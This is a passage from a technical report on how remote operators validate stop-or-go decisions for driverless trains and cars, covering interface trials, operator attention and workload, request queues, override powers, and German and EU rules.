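The experiment did not measure whether the answers were right, so it cannot show which method is safest. The low workload of the three buttons may be a warning sign, because the operator can press "free" without working out where the vehicle will go, and pressing it takes no more effort when the obstacle is real than when it is a false alarm. Drawing a path forces the operator to look along it, which may reveal a problem that a label would not, such as too little room beside a barrier.

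Every participant rated the relevance of the front camera view 7 out of 7, the highest score, while information about the sensors averaged 2.4 and the map 1.7. Nick and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these ratings, because the data on the middle screen never changed and no sensor ever failed. An operator whose lidar was off would have more use for the sensor display.

In the second experiment, Nick, Lamesic and Deml (2026) had 35 participants either select a manoeuvre suggested by the system or draw their own path. They found no significant difference in usability or user experience. Their poster, which adds results left out of the published paper, reports usability scores of 114.5 and 115.1 out of 150, and workload scores of 47.4 and 46.8 out of 100. The methods differed in speed, with average completion times of 16.9 and 20.2 seconds (p = .013, one-sided). The faster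 method was presumably selection, since it doesn't require drawing a path.

Three seconds hardly matter to a stopped train or to most stopped cars, but the quality of the suggestions matters far more. An operator who draws a path can include a detour that the software did not consider, while one who chooses from three bad plans may select the least bad. Every list of manoeuvres therefore needs a "none of these" option. Nick and colleagues propose combining the methods, offering system plans as alternatives and letting the operator draw a path when the situation needs more spatial freedom. They also list decision quality among the measures for future work, and a railway would need that measure before choosing either method.

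*Introducing ROADS* (2025) produced a somewhat different ranking. Its 23 participants used path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance to answer requests from up to four vehicles at once. They clearly preferred path planning, which also had the highest usability but lower satisfaction, and they resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance. Drawing a path had done well in Karlsruhe, where requests arrived one after another. Handling several requests at once may explain the difference, but the prototypes also differed, and versions of the same method can perform differently.

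### Commands in place of paths

Felix Tener and Joel Lanir, researchers at the University of Haifa, have developed an interface in which the operator gives a command, such as "pass on the left", and the vehicle controls its own steering and speed. They justify this approach in *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles* on the grounds that existing forms of remote operation are difficult.

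According to Nick and colleagues, an early tablet version showed only the most critical vehicle information, with little context, and suggested manoeuvres that the operator could easily select. The later prototype in *Guiding, Not Driving* (2025) simulates complete exchanges between operator and vehicle in three scenarios. Fourteen domain experts tried it in a study of acceptance and usability, and the researchers used the study to derive guidelines for command-based interfaces.

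Commands suit an operator who already understands the scene. They also produce a more useful record than a plain "Yes", since "pass on the left" states what the operator meant the vehicle to do. But a tablet that shows little context gives an operator few ways to tell that a suggested manoeuvre is wrong, and ratings of acceptance and usability do not measure whether operators would notice the error.

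On a railway, only a few commands would be useful: stay, move to a named point at a given speed, sound the horn and wait, or request staff. Because a train has so few possible movements, most of the operator's work is establishing the facts before giving a command.

### Recommendation first or judgement first

An operator who reads "loose plastic, continue at 5 km/h?" before looking at the picture will tend to look for loose plastic. Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later judgement. A designer can counter it with cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. For example, the interface can hide the recommendation until the operator has entered an answer.

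Giving advice first helps when the advice is good. Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues (2023), in *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that advised remote drivers in a simulator while they overtook a slow vehicle or passed through a traffic light. The advice reduced their mental load and improved their driving. But those drivers had to act while moving, so they had more to gain from less mental effort than the operator of a stopped train does.

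The danger arises when the advice is wrong. In one experiment, participants failed to override the AI's mistaken verdicts on medical images. In the house-price experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues, people gave their own estimate before seeing the software's prediction and still benefited from it. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the order of judgement and advice, and estimating a house price involves nothing comparable to the possibility that a person is under a piece of plastic.

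The invented example of 1,000 requests illustrates how it could help to have operators answer before they see the system's recommendation. The system wrongly recommends "go" for two real obstacles, and an operator judging independently misses 5% of such obstacles. Suppose that reading "go" first raises that share to 30%, and that some operators who answer first drop half of their objections after seeing the system's "go".

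| Order and behaviour | Expected releases towards an obstacle | Probability *p* of an obstacle after a release |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first, every objection stands | 0.1 | 0.00011 |
| Recommendation first | 0.6 | 0.00066 |
| Judgement first, half the objections abandoned | 1.05 | 0.0011 |

In the last row, the operator catches 1.9 of the two obstacles but then gives up half of those catches (0.95). With the 0.1 missed outright, that makes 1.05 missed obstacles, which is worse than showing the recommendation first. These numbers are assumptions, but in general, asking for a judgement first only helps if the interface protects that judgement afterwards. An operator who has answered "stay" should need new evidence to change it to "go", such as a fresh picture or a report from the crew. The drawback is that mistaken objections also require a second look.

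The interface has to hide both "go" and "stay" recommendations or neither. If it hid only "go" recommendations, because wrongly accepting "stay" causes no more than a delay, operators would soon learn that a hidden recommendation means "go".

Outlines can help an operator find faint shapes in fog, so hiding everything the system knows would also go too far. A reasonable compromise is to show the pictures, their age, the detected objects and the unseen areas first, and to withhold the proposed action and the reassuring label "plastic sheeting" until the operator has answered. This order reduces anchoring but doesn't eliminate it, because the outlines may still draw attention away from an unmarked person.

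Because "go" is nearly always right, operators can also come to answer out of habit, without making the judgement the question is meant to force. A specific question such as "What is holding down the middle of the sheeting?" makes this harder than "Go or stay?" does, because the operator has to look at the picture to answer it.

The Austin prompt, as quoted by NTSB, contained a question but no recommendation, so the agent made a judgement without first seeing one from the system. This gave no protection because the car acted on the answer as soon as it arrived. Getting the human's judgement first is a safeguard only when the system has its own assessment and stays stopped if the two disagree.

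### The replies an interface should allow

For most stop-or-go decisions, an operator needs at least five possible replies, not just "Yes" and "No". They are shown here for a request to pass over the sheeting at 5 km/h.

| Reply | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | "Continue as proposed" | The train moves within the approved stretch, provided that the scene has not changed since the operator looked |
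| Refuse | "Stay, raised middle unexplained" | The train stays stopped, and the system does not repeat the request without new evidence |
| Modify | "Go forward ten metres, then stop" | The system checks the change against its limits and displays the new plan before the train moves |
| Ask for another view | "Show the left side of the coaches" | The train stays stopped while the system supplies the view or reports that it has none |
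| Escalate | "Train crew to inspect" | The train stays stopped, and the next person receives the pictures and the operator's notes |

The system should limit how often it repeats a refused request, because each repeat gives the operator another chance to miss the obstacle. Suppose each look has an independent 5% chance of missing a real obstacle. If the system asks up to three times and acts on the first "go", the chance of a wrong release is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Sending each repeat to a different operator would not reduce that chance, and might increase it if the operators don't know about the earlier refusals. A refusal and its reason should therefore stay attached to the request until someone resolves the refusal.

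A short list of reasons tied to the five claims would make refusals more useful. "Nothing there" would point engineers to a false alarm, "wrong track" to an error in position, and "view blocked" to a missing camera. The operator should be able to refuse first and give the reason afterwards, because an extra step before refusing would make accepting the easier choice.

A modified plan needs the same check as the original, because it can look cautious and still leave a claim unchecked. Moving the train ten metres forward at 5 km/h would give a closer view of the sheeting, and the train could easily stop short of it. But the move would endanger the passenger beside the third coach just as much as the original proposal, so the check should start with the ground beside the train.

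Asking for another view should take as little effort as accepting. If "go" takes one press and a new picture takes three menus, operators under pressure will tend to choose "go". "Cannot tell" could share a button with the request for another view, since both mean that the operator needs more information and both leave the vehicle where it is. The system can then offer information that might help the operator decide, such as a replay of the last minute.

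When an operator escalates a decision, someone must accept the request, and the operator should see who has accepted it and when to expect an answer. While the request waits in a colleague's queue, the train is safe from the obstacle but its passengers are stranded. If nobody replies, whether because the link has failed or the operator has stepped away, the vehicle should stay stopped.

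## Attention, time and workload

A human check, including a request for another view of the sheeting, is useful only if the operator has time to study the picture and can make out what it shows. Interpreting the scene is harder remotely, because a video link leaves out much of what a driver in the cab perceives and the operator starts watching only after the train has stopped. The operator may also have been idle for the past hour, or have six other vehicles waiting for an answer.

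### What a video link leaves out

A driver in the cab feels the train slow down, hears a shout from the trackside, sees depth with two eyes and can lean out of the window. A remote operator has only a flat picture and some numbers. Two trials in R2DATO, a Europe's Rail project on automated and remote train operation, show what difference this makes.

In February and March 2024, 24 drivers from Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) controlled a locomotive in a Zurich shunting yard from an office several kilometres away, at up to 30 km/h. *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations* (Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 36 sessions, some by day and some at night.

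| Object | How often drivers recognised it in time | Average distance when they reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Orange safety vest, representing a person | Always | 122 m |
| Red stop board | Always | 106 m |
| Ground-level signal changing to stop | Always | 89 m |
| Brake shoe on the rail | About one time in five | 43 m |

In most of the brake shoe runs, a safety driver on the locomotive had to brake before the remote driver saw anything. *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (Rappo, Wyss and Napoli, 2026), SBB's own report on the trial, gives an average video delay of about half a second. At the braking rate used earlier, a passenger train would need about 43 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and the delay would add about four metres. On average, even the drivers who recognised the shoe would have done so slightly too late to stop such a train before reaching it. The trial included no comparison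 runs from the cab, so it does not show how many shoes a driver on board would have missed.

The drivers often noticed that something looked odd long before they could identify it. An operator deciding on a release may therefore see track that looks empty 80 metres ahead but be unable to rule out a small object there. Rappo and colleagues recommend that the main screen show objects as small as a brake shoe at 100 metres. Until it does, the obstacle display should mark how far ahead operators have reliably recognised small objects in tests, and a release should extend no further than that.

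The radio link can carry sharper images from a stopped train because, as Rappo and colleagues note, a longer delay is acceptable while the vehicle is stationary. The display could combine a detailed still picture with a short, coarser video clip, because a still would not show the edge of the sheeting moving in the wind.

The Dutch trial involved higher speeds, up to 125 km/h. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 92 runs in which drivers in Utrecht controlled a regional train about 120 kilometres away. The drivers stopped an average of 0.3 metres from a platform marker, but some missed it by more than 20 metres. The average counts stops before the marker as positive and stops beyond it as negative, so large errors can cancel out. Drivers also frequently thought they were closer to a buffer stop than they were. Several accidentally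 reached 132 km/h, and explained that they could not feel the speed.

One remote driver missed a yellow signal on a route where yellow signals were unusual, then mistook the next signal, which was red, for yellow. The safety driver on board intervened. Braakman and colleagues attribute the mistake to the poor distinction between red and yellow on the screen, tiredness, unfamiliarity with the system and the driver's expectations. An operator who has just read "track clear" would similarly expect to see a clear track when looking at an unclear picture.

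The trials' difficulties suggest several requirements for an obstacle display:

| Difficulty in the trials | What the obstacle display should provide |
|---|---|
| Drivers misjudged distances | A metre scale along the track, and the measured distance to the object |
| Drivers could not feel or reliably see their speed | Speed in tenths of a kilometre per hour, near the centre of the picture |
| Drivers found it hard to estimate where the train would stop | A line marking the stopping point if the train moves off at the proposed speed and then brakes |
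| Drivers had no sound from outside and could not call to people | Microphones, and an intercom to staff at the trackside |
| Cameras left blind spots beside and behind the front of the vehicle | Extra cameras, and shading over the areas they still do not cover |
| Colours looked wrong and steady lamps flickered | The signal's state as data from the signalling system, next to the picture |

Rappo and colleagues recommend the distance scale, the speed display, the sound links and the extra cameras. However, a scale drawn on the picture is correct only at track level. A branch hanging above the rails would look farther away than it is, so the display also needs a distance measured by lidar or another sensor.

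In the Dutch trial, some trackside lamps appeared to go out for a while because their power supply interacted with the camera's exposure setting. The same kind of effect could make an active school bus's lights appear to be off.

### Arriving in the middle of a scene

A driver in the cab knows which track the train is on from having just driven there, but a remote operator may connect to a train on a line they have never seen. Before judging whether someone near the track is likely to step onto it, the operator must establish where the train is, which way it faces and what it was doing before it stopped.

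One of the Swiss drivers said, "Orientation is difficult when you are suddenly transferred." When Dreßler and colleagues asked drivers to state the locomotive's position by track or signal number, the drivers were right in only 65% of 34 attempts, although most of them knew the yard very well. They were right in 57% of attempts with a live track diagram and 72% without it, but the difference was not significant.

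The satellite map in the trial showed the direction of travel only while the locomotive was moving, so it would not show an operator which way a stopped train was facing. Rappo and colleagues also warn that a traffic controller may confirm a wrong position because another vehicle is standing there. An operator who telephones to ask whether a crossing is clear could similarly get a truthful answer about the wrong crossing. The display should therefore show the train's exact position and the camera's viewing direction on the signalling plan, and give the operator the track and crossing numbers to read out during the call.

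The Dutch drivers relied on their knowledge of the route more than they would in the cab, comparing objects beside the track with what they remembered. They made little use of a map, but they stayed with the same train all day. Braakman and colleagues expect a map to matter more when operators switch between trains, as operators who answer requests would constantly do.

Some Swiss drivers asked for a replay function. In the sheeting example, a replay of the 20 seconds before the stop could show whether the plastic blew onto the track or was already there. It might also show a person walking towards the plastic. The replay should continue past the stop to the live picture, with the time on screen, so that the operator does not mistake an old view for the present one.

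### The first seconds after a request

An alarm with no explanation leaves the operator to work out what it refers to. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2025) used an online experiment to test how well 160 participants, 28 of them working train drivers, could do this.

Each participant completed two blocks of four requests to take over. Between requests, they only monitored a simulated remote operator's workplace in one block, and in the other they also worked on a demanding visual search task. After each request, participants watched ten seconds of video and had to find the reason for the request within the first five seconds. The reason could be in the front camera view, the train data or a message window. The screen then went blank, and participants reported what they had found. Some participants received only a warning tone, while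 for others the request also directed their attention to the critical part of the screen.

On average, participants identified 5.3 of the eight reasons. The search task reduced the odds of identifying a reason by about a third (odds ratio 0.66, p = .020), and attention guidance more than doubled them (odds ratio 2.18, p = .003). By these ratios, someone who would otherwise identify 66% of the reasons would identify about 56% with the search task and 81% with guidance. The train drivers did no better than the other participants.

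The researchers also asked 16 questions about the whole situation once per block. Participants answered 52.3% correctly, and scored about 5.5 percentage points higher in the block with the search task. Schackmann and colleagues suggest that the task kept people alert, but that they lost the first few seconds switching away from it. An operator could therefore understand the train's overall situation well and still miss the reason it stopped.

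An operator reviewing a stopped train has minutes instead of five seconds, so a slow start should do less harm. But what the operator notices first can still shape the rest of the review. The guidance in this experiment also pointed to the true reason, so the results do not show what happens when a system highlights the wrong place, such as the sheeting instead of the passenger beside the third coach.

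The obstacle display should mark the detected object and give the reason for the stop in words. Once the operator has looked at the object, the display should mark the unchecked areas just as clearly. When a validation request arrives, any other task should disappear from the operator's screens.

### Long quiet periods

The better the automation works, the less the operator has to do between requests. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of this underload. Long periods of monitoring cause boredom and fatigue, and people become worse at noticing anomalies. Operators may also come to rely on the system too much, and rare but serious errors can occur when they suddenly have to intervene after a long period of inactivity. The report cites incidents at Notting Hill Gate on the London Underground in 2018 and on the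 Bucharest Metro in 2019 as examples of boredom contributing to human error.

These conclusions come from earlier research and expert judgement, mostly about GoA2 drivers, who sit in the cab and must notice problems themselves. They apply less directly to a remote operator who waits for an alarm. Such an operator can let their attention wander between requests without missing one, as long as they are fully alert again before answering.

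Skill loss may be the greater danger for validation. Dressler and colleagues warn that drivers who rarely control a train can lose their feel for speed, their knowledge of the route and their ability to make decisions in critical situations. Train drivers use this experience to interpret a pram beside the track or an object on a rail. An operator who has spent five years answering validation requests may have lost much of it, and a new recruit may never have had it.

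Extra work between requests could relieve the boredom, but the experiment by Schackmann and colleagues shows that it can also slow the operator's response. Their results don't show how people perform after hours of inactivity. On a scale where 100 is ideal, participants rated their workload at 119 in the monitoring block and 134 with the search task, so on average they felt overloaded in both.

One Swiss driver suggested alternating between remote control and work on the locomotive, which could help maintain skills that remote work does not use. A railway that tests its operators with recorded scenes could also use the scenes for practice during quiet periods, as long as a real request interrupted the exercise immediately.

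### One operator, many vehicles

Remote assistance saves staff only if each operator serves several vehicles. The number of vehicles alone is a poor guide to whether this is safe, because workload depends on how often the vehicles send requests and how long each one takes to answer.

Suppose an operator receives *λ* requests per hour and needs an average of *s* hours for each. The operator is busy for a fraction *ρ* = *λs* of the time. If requests arrive independently and at random, and most reviews are short but a few are long, the average wait before a review begins is approximately

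*W* = *ρs*/(1 − *ρ*).

The formula is standard for such queues, and the figures below are invented.

| Requests per hour | Average review time | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 min | 33% | 1 min |
| 20 | 2 min | 67% | 4 min |
| 20 | 2.5 min | 83% | 12.5 min |
| 27 | 2 min | 90% | 18 min |

If an operator received 30 requests per hour and each took two minutes, the queue would keep growing. Waiting times rise steeply well before that point, because a busy operator has little spare time to catch up after a cluster of requests.

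The second and third rows matter most for validation. If an operator spends another 30 seconds on each request, perhaps to get a fresh picture, the average vehicle waits an extra eight and a half minutes. If the same operator glanced at each picture for 30 seconds and pressed a button, the average wait would be six seconds. Judging staff by waiting times would therefore reward the operator who checked least.

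Rappo and colleagues recommend allowing the operator a break between two remote-controlled movements to adjust to the new situation. A 30-second break after every request would affect the queue about as much as making each review 30 seconds longer. Rappo and colleagues also recommend having other operators nearby to give a second opinion in unclear cases, which takes up their time. Any staffing plan has to include time for both, or operators will skip them when the centre is busy.

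With a small fleet, waits are shorter than the formula predicts because a vehicle already in the queue cannot send a new request. For 20 vehicles that each request help about once an hour, the average wait is about 2.5 minutes instead of four.

Sharing requests among operators also shortens waits. If two operators each receive 20 requests per hour and reviews take two minutes, vehicles wait four minutes on average. If the operators share a single queue, the average wait falls to 1.6 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. However, each operator then deals with twice as many vehicles, and perhaps with lines they do not know. Grouping operators by region is a compromise between shorter waits and better local knowledge.

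The Russian developer NIIAS gives a figure of four trains per operator for the Lastochka, but this is hard to judge without knowing how often each train would send a request. The metro detector would cause 36 false stops on a 20-kilometre trip. If each stop occupied an operator for two minutes, the total would be 72 minutes, for a trip that would take 30 minutes without stops at an average speed of 40 km/h. One operator could not reliably serve even two trains with such a detector. Reducing false alarms would help far more than asking the operator to work faster.

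### The San Francisco power failure

The queueing formula assumes that requests are independent of each other. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco gave many driverless cars the same reason to request help at the same time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that nearly a third of the city lost power. Traffic lights went dark, and police directed traffic by hand at some junctions.

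Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before they proceed. During a power outage in San Francisco, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed some answers. Waymo acknowledges that these delays contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

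Waymo does not report the number of requests, the number of people answering them or the waiting times. An invented example shows how such a backlog develops. Four operators who need one minute per request can answer 240 requests an hour. On an ordinary day they receive 40 an hour, so they are busy a sixth of the time. During a power outage, requests rise to 400 an hour. After one hour, 160 vehicles are waiting, and a new request waits 40 minutes. Even if requests then immediately return to 40 an hour, the operators need another 48 minutes to clear the backlog.

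Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in the service, and is now giving the cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This outside information may well be better evidence than a person's hurried look at the camera picture the car already has. But it only confirms that the power is off, and the car still has to determine whether the junction is clear. Waymo does not report how often people refused a confirmation, which would help to show how much protection the change removes.

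A storm could cause a similar surge on a railway by blowing branches onto several lines within minutes. A larger share of the requests would also involve real obstacles, so operators would have the least time per request when each one needed more careful checking. The radio link may also fail when demand surges. During the Dutch trial, a festival with 17,500 visitors near the line overloaded the mobile network, and the drivers repeatedly lost their connection to the train.

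A control centre therefore has to plan for simultaneous requests as well as the average number. It can keep extra staff on call and reserve network capacity. It can also hold vehicles at stations or depots before they enter the affected area, since a train at a platform can wait for an answer without stranding anyone. Vehicles that have already stopped should each send one request and update it when the scene changes, instead of adding a new one to the queue every minute.

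### When a queue should affect the decision

Pressure to answer quickly mostly favours "go", because a vehicle that gets permission to move leaves the queue, while one told to stay usually needs another look a few minutes later. But the vehicles waiting elsewhere don't affect whether this track is clear. If the probability *p* of an obstacle is above the limit in the release rule, the operator should answer "stay" and turn to the next request.

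A blocked line increases *D*, the loss from staying. Suppose the stopped train holds up three others on a single-track line for the same length of time. If all four delays count equally, *D* is four times as large, and the limit for a release at normal speed rises from about 0.0001 to 0.0004. The operator still needs to be 99.96% sure that the track is clear. Moving at walking pace raises the limit more, to 0.001 in the earlier example, even if no other train is waiting.

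On a road, the vehicle behind may be an ambulance, and a few minutes' delay could be fatal. This can justify accepting more risk to the car or its surroundings, but pulling over may let the ambulance through without the car having to pass the obstacle. The operator needs a view behind the car to see the ambulance.

A queue can also be a good reason to end a check that has already succeeded. Suppose *p* is 0.00005, half the limit for normal speed, and another minute of checking would reveal 80% of any remaining obstacles. If *C* is 10,000 times *D*, the extra check reduces the expected collision loss by 0.8 × 0.00005 × 10,000*D*, or 0.4*D*. If *D* is the cost of ten minutes' delay, the extra check is worth four minutes of delay.

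An extra minute spent reviewing a decision delays this train and every vehicle in the queue. It is worthwhile if two others are waiting, since the total delay is three minutes, but not if ten are waiting. With ten waiting, the operator should release the train and go to the next vehicle.

Operators cannot work out which checks to skip during a surge of requests, but the control centre can decide beforehand which checks every release requires and which ones operators may skip when the queue is long. A supervisor should monitor the queue and call in help. The operator's screen should show only the current request and any delay that affects its value of *D*.

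## Who may override and who is responsible

The case for a human check assumes that operators have the power to refuse a decision. Without it, enough time and a clear picture are of little use to them. In practice, this power consists of several powers, and an operator may have some but not others.

### Four powers

| Power | What the operator does | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halts a moving vehicle | Delay, and some danger from the stop itself |
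| Holding | Keeps a vehicle stopped although the system proposes to go | Delay |
| Releasing | Lets a stopped vehicle go when the system also considers the way clear | A collision with something both of them missed |
| Overruling | Sends a vehicle on while the system still wants to stay stopped | A collision with something the system had detected |

Keeping a stationary vehicle stopped requires almost no evidence of an obstacle. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as the delay, a one-in-10,000 chance of an obstacle is reason enough to stay. Stopping a moving vehicle requires slightly more evidence, because halting a train in a burning tunnel or a car in a fast lane may leave it worse off. Germany's Road Traffic Act defines the minimal-risk state as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, whether the vehicle or its human supervisor initiates it (reproduced in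 Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, 2026). A stop button that brings the vehicle to this state is safer than one that simply locks the brakes.

Releasing and overruling look the same to the operator, who presses "go" in both cases. Let *S* mean that the signals and traffic rules permit movement, *N* that the system detects no reason to stay stopped, and *H* that the human has answered "go".

- Releasing: the vehicle moves only if *S*, *N* and *H* are all true.
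- Overruling: the vehicle moves if *S* and *H* are true, even though *N* is false.

A release requires human approval in addition to the system's, so a careless "go" does harm only when the system is also wrong. When a human overrules the system, the human's decision replaces the system's.

In the invented example of 1,000 requests, the system recommended "stay" for 18 of the 20 real obstacles and for 49 of the 980 clear tracks. Suppose the operator judges these 67 cases as accurately as before, missing 5% of obstacles and passing 97% of clear tracks, and the vehicle obeys every "go". On average, it then sets off towards 0.9 obstacles and along 47.5 clear tracks, so the probability of an obstacle after a "go" is about 0.019. Although the operator has looked just as carefully, this is about 170 times the probability when the system and the operator agreed (0.00011), and almost 190 times the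 limit for normal speed.

More evidence can close that gap. If telephone calls are as reliable as in the earlier example, the operator needs two "all clear" answers before moving at walking pace and four before moving at normal speed. The best evidence also explains why the system reports an obstacle, as when a crew member finds a wet leaf stuck to the lidar housing. An operator who sees nothing on the screen still has no explanation for the detection.

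### A train that waits for the cow

One draft rule for driverless trains does not allow any override. *Tool Support for Validation of Formal System Models* (Kamburjan and Stromberg, 2019) describes a computer model of German railway operations that includes draft rules for driverless operation (GoA4). The draft adds one requirement to the ordinary rulebook, that a train must halt before any obstacle it detects. In the test scenario, a cow stands directly in front of a signal at "Halt". The train stops and waits until the cow has left the track, even if the signal changes to "Go" first. If the cow leaves first, the train keeps waiting for the signal.

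Kamburjan and Stromberg wanted to check that the new rule did not interfere with the old ones. In this scenario it did not, because each condition can only hold the train back. The scenario contains no remote operator. If the "cow" were a persistent false alarm, a train that followed this rule alone would never leave. The underlying rules may allow it to leave in such a case, but they are not public.

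Railways already let a person overrule one kind of technical stop. When a signal fails and shows "Halt", the train dispatcher may order a train past it. Kamburjan and Stromberg simulated a change to this procedure in the Frankfurt City Tunnel, with two trains running five minutes apart. Under the old rule, the first train could pass the failed signal and continue at up to 60 km/h, and the second train reached its final station after 1,027 seconds. Under the new rule, the first train has to drive on sight, which in a tunnel means 6 km/h. The second train then arrived after 1,487 seconds, seven minutes and 40 seconds later than under the old rule, although about four minutes of that delay came from inefficient dispatching in the model.

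A false obstacle report could follow the same pattern, with the operator allowed to overrule it only if the train then runs at walking pace. The comparison is limited, because a driver who proceeds on sight can see obstacles directly, while a driverless train at walking pace still depends on the detection system that the operator has just overruled.

### What German law requires of vehicle and supervisor

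Germany has some of the most detailed rules on releasing a stopped road vehicle. According to a notification published by the European Commission, the Act on Autonomous Driving, which amended the Road Traffic Act, came into force on 28 July 2021, and a technical ordinance followed on 1 July 2022. The Act creates a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and release manoeuvres for it. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that the supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly, but must be alerted when a manoeuvre needs to be released or the vehicle deactivated.

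According to the Library of Congress (2021) summary, the Act requires the vehicle to put itself into the minimal-risk state if it could continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to get past a parked van. The Act also requires the vehicle to be able to propose manoeuvres for continuing the journey, and to supply data that lets the supervisor decide whether to release one. The ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), is looser, providing only that the driving function "can" propose manoeuvres and supply sufficient data for judging the situation. It does not define "sufficient", so one manufacturer might supply a single front camera image of unknown age, while another supplies live video, lidar and a map of the areas the sensors cannot see.

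A committee of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, recommended wording that gives the supervisor the task of assessing the manoeuvre and releasing the vehicle for it. The duty to release applies only if the data allow the supervisor to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. A supervisor who cannot tell what is under the sheeting therefore has no duty to release the vehicle.

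Under the ordinance, the supervisor has to investigate what triggered a minimal-risk state and whether it was necessary, and document the result, before ending it. If a defect caused the stop, a person has to drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it has to be removed first and the stop investigated afterwards using stored driving data.

Approval to run the service also depends on the power to refuse. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, must prove that deactivation and release are possible at all times throughout the approved area, and the authority must withdraw approval if they no longer are.

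The ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. They may use assistants with three years' experience in transport, whose annual training ends with a practical test that includes simulated disruptions. The test does not have to include a wrong proposal from the vehicle, although only a wrong proposal would show whether an assistant checks proposals before approving them.

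### When the vehicle can reject a human "go"

Under the German ordinance, the supervisor can stop, hold and release, but cannot overrule the driving function. The driving function must validate any manoeuvre the supervisor sets, and must not carry it out if it would endanger other people. The driving function remains responsible for executing the manoeuvre safely or not executing it.

In *Teleoperation for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Nick and Deml describe an operator who sends a clearance or manoeuvre back to the vehicle, which still controls its own steering and speed. Other designs leave less to the vehicle's judgement.

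| Design | If the human "go" is wrong | If the system's alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle rejects dangerous manoeuvres | It stays, provided that it detects the danger | It stays until someone drives it by hand or removes it |
| Vehicle treats the human answer as fact | It goes, because nothing contradicts the answer | It goes |
| Vehicle ignores one object, over a short stretch, at walking pace | It goes slowly, and other detections can still stop it | It goes after a delay |
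| Train halts for every detected obstacle, with no human release | No human "go" exists | It waits until the detection ends |

Letting the vehicle reject a manoeuvre protects only people it can detect. If the supervisor and the software both miss a child, the software will not stop the supervisor from releasing the car towards the child. It also does not help if the software discards its own uncertainty once the operator answers a question, such as the one in Austin about the bus's signals.

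If a German vehicle falsely detects a pedestrian, it will stay stopped even if its supervisor is certain nobody is there. The ordinance allows someone to drive it manually, either from a seat inside or, at walking pace, with a remote control from no more than six metres away. Whoever overrides the alarm is therefore at the scene and can inspect the supposed obstacle directly. This arrangement is sensible in a city, where staff may arrive in 20 minutes, but it would work poorly for a train on a remote line at night.

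For rail, the third design in the table is therefore the most practical, as long as the conditions are strict. The system should report what it still detects and why, the operator should have evidence from another source, and a second person should agree. The permission should expire when the train has passed the object or after a few minutes. The control centre should also count how often operators overrule the detector. If they do so ten times a shift, they are compensating for a bad detector and will eventually overrule it when it is right.

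### How far the EU AI Act applies

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, are closely relevant to this problem. Article 13 requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, with instructions that state its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the system to let the people who oversee it understand those limitations, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt.

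Articles 13 and 14 of the Act, on transparency and human oversight, do not apply to high-risk AI in products that fall under the laws in Section B of Annex I. These laws include Directive 2016/797 on rail interoperability and Regulation 2018/858 on the approval of motor vehicles. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to such products, chiefly the classification rule and the articles that amend the sectoral laws. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, places many railway applications in the high-risk category, which may well be right. But it does not follow for trains that the Act imposes stringent requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight, as the paper concludes.

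The Act's requirements for high-risk systems can still have an indirect effect, because Articles 106 and 107 oblige the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts certain future rules on rail and motor vehicles. Until such rules exist, a railway that gives its operators a "go" button but no picture does not breach Article 14, though it may well breach railway safety law.

The exception may not cover every system. The rail directive excludes metros, so it does not make a metro's obstacle detector high-risk. Annex III of the Act separately lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A court might conceivably apply that category to software in a robotaxi control centre, in which case Articles 13 and 14 would apply directly to the software.

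The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date makes Articles 13 and 14 binding on a mainline train or an ordinary car, because whether they apply there depends on future sectoral rules.

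Whoever writes those rules should not copy Article 14, which lets the overseer "disregard, override or reverse" the output without distinguishing a "go" from a "stay". Reversing a "stay" may kill someone, whereas reversing a "go" delays the journey by some minutes. Read literally, the article would also be hard to reconcile with the German ordinance, which deliberately withholds the power to overrule a vehicle that detects danger.

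### What rail safety law requires

For mainline railways, EU Regulation 402/2013 sets out a binding common method for assessing risk. A company proposing a significant technical, operational or organisational change must define the system, identify its hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. An independent body then assesses how the company applied the method. Replacing the driver's judgement with a detector and a remote operator would almost certainly count as a significant change.

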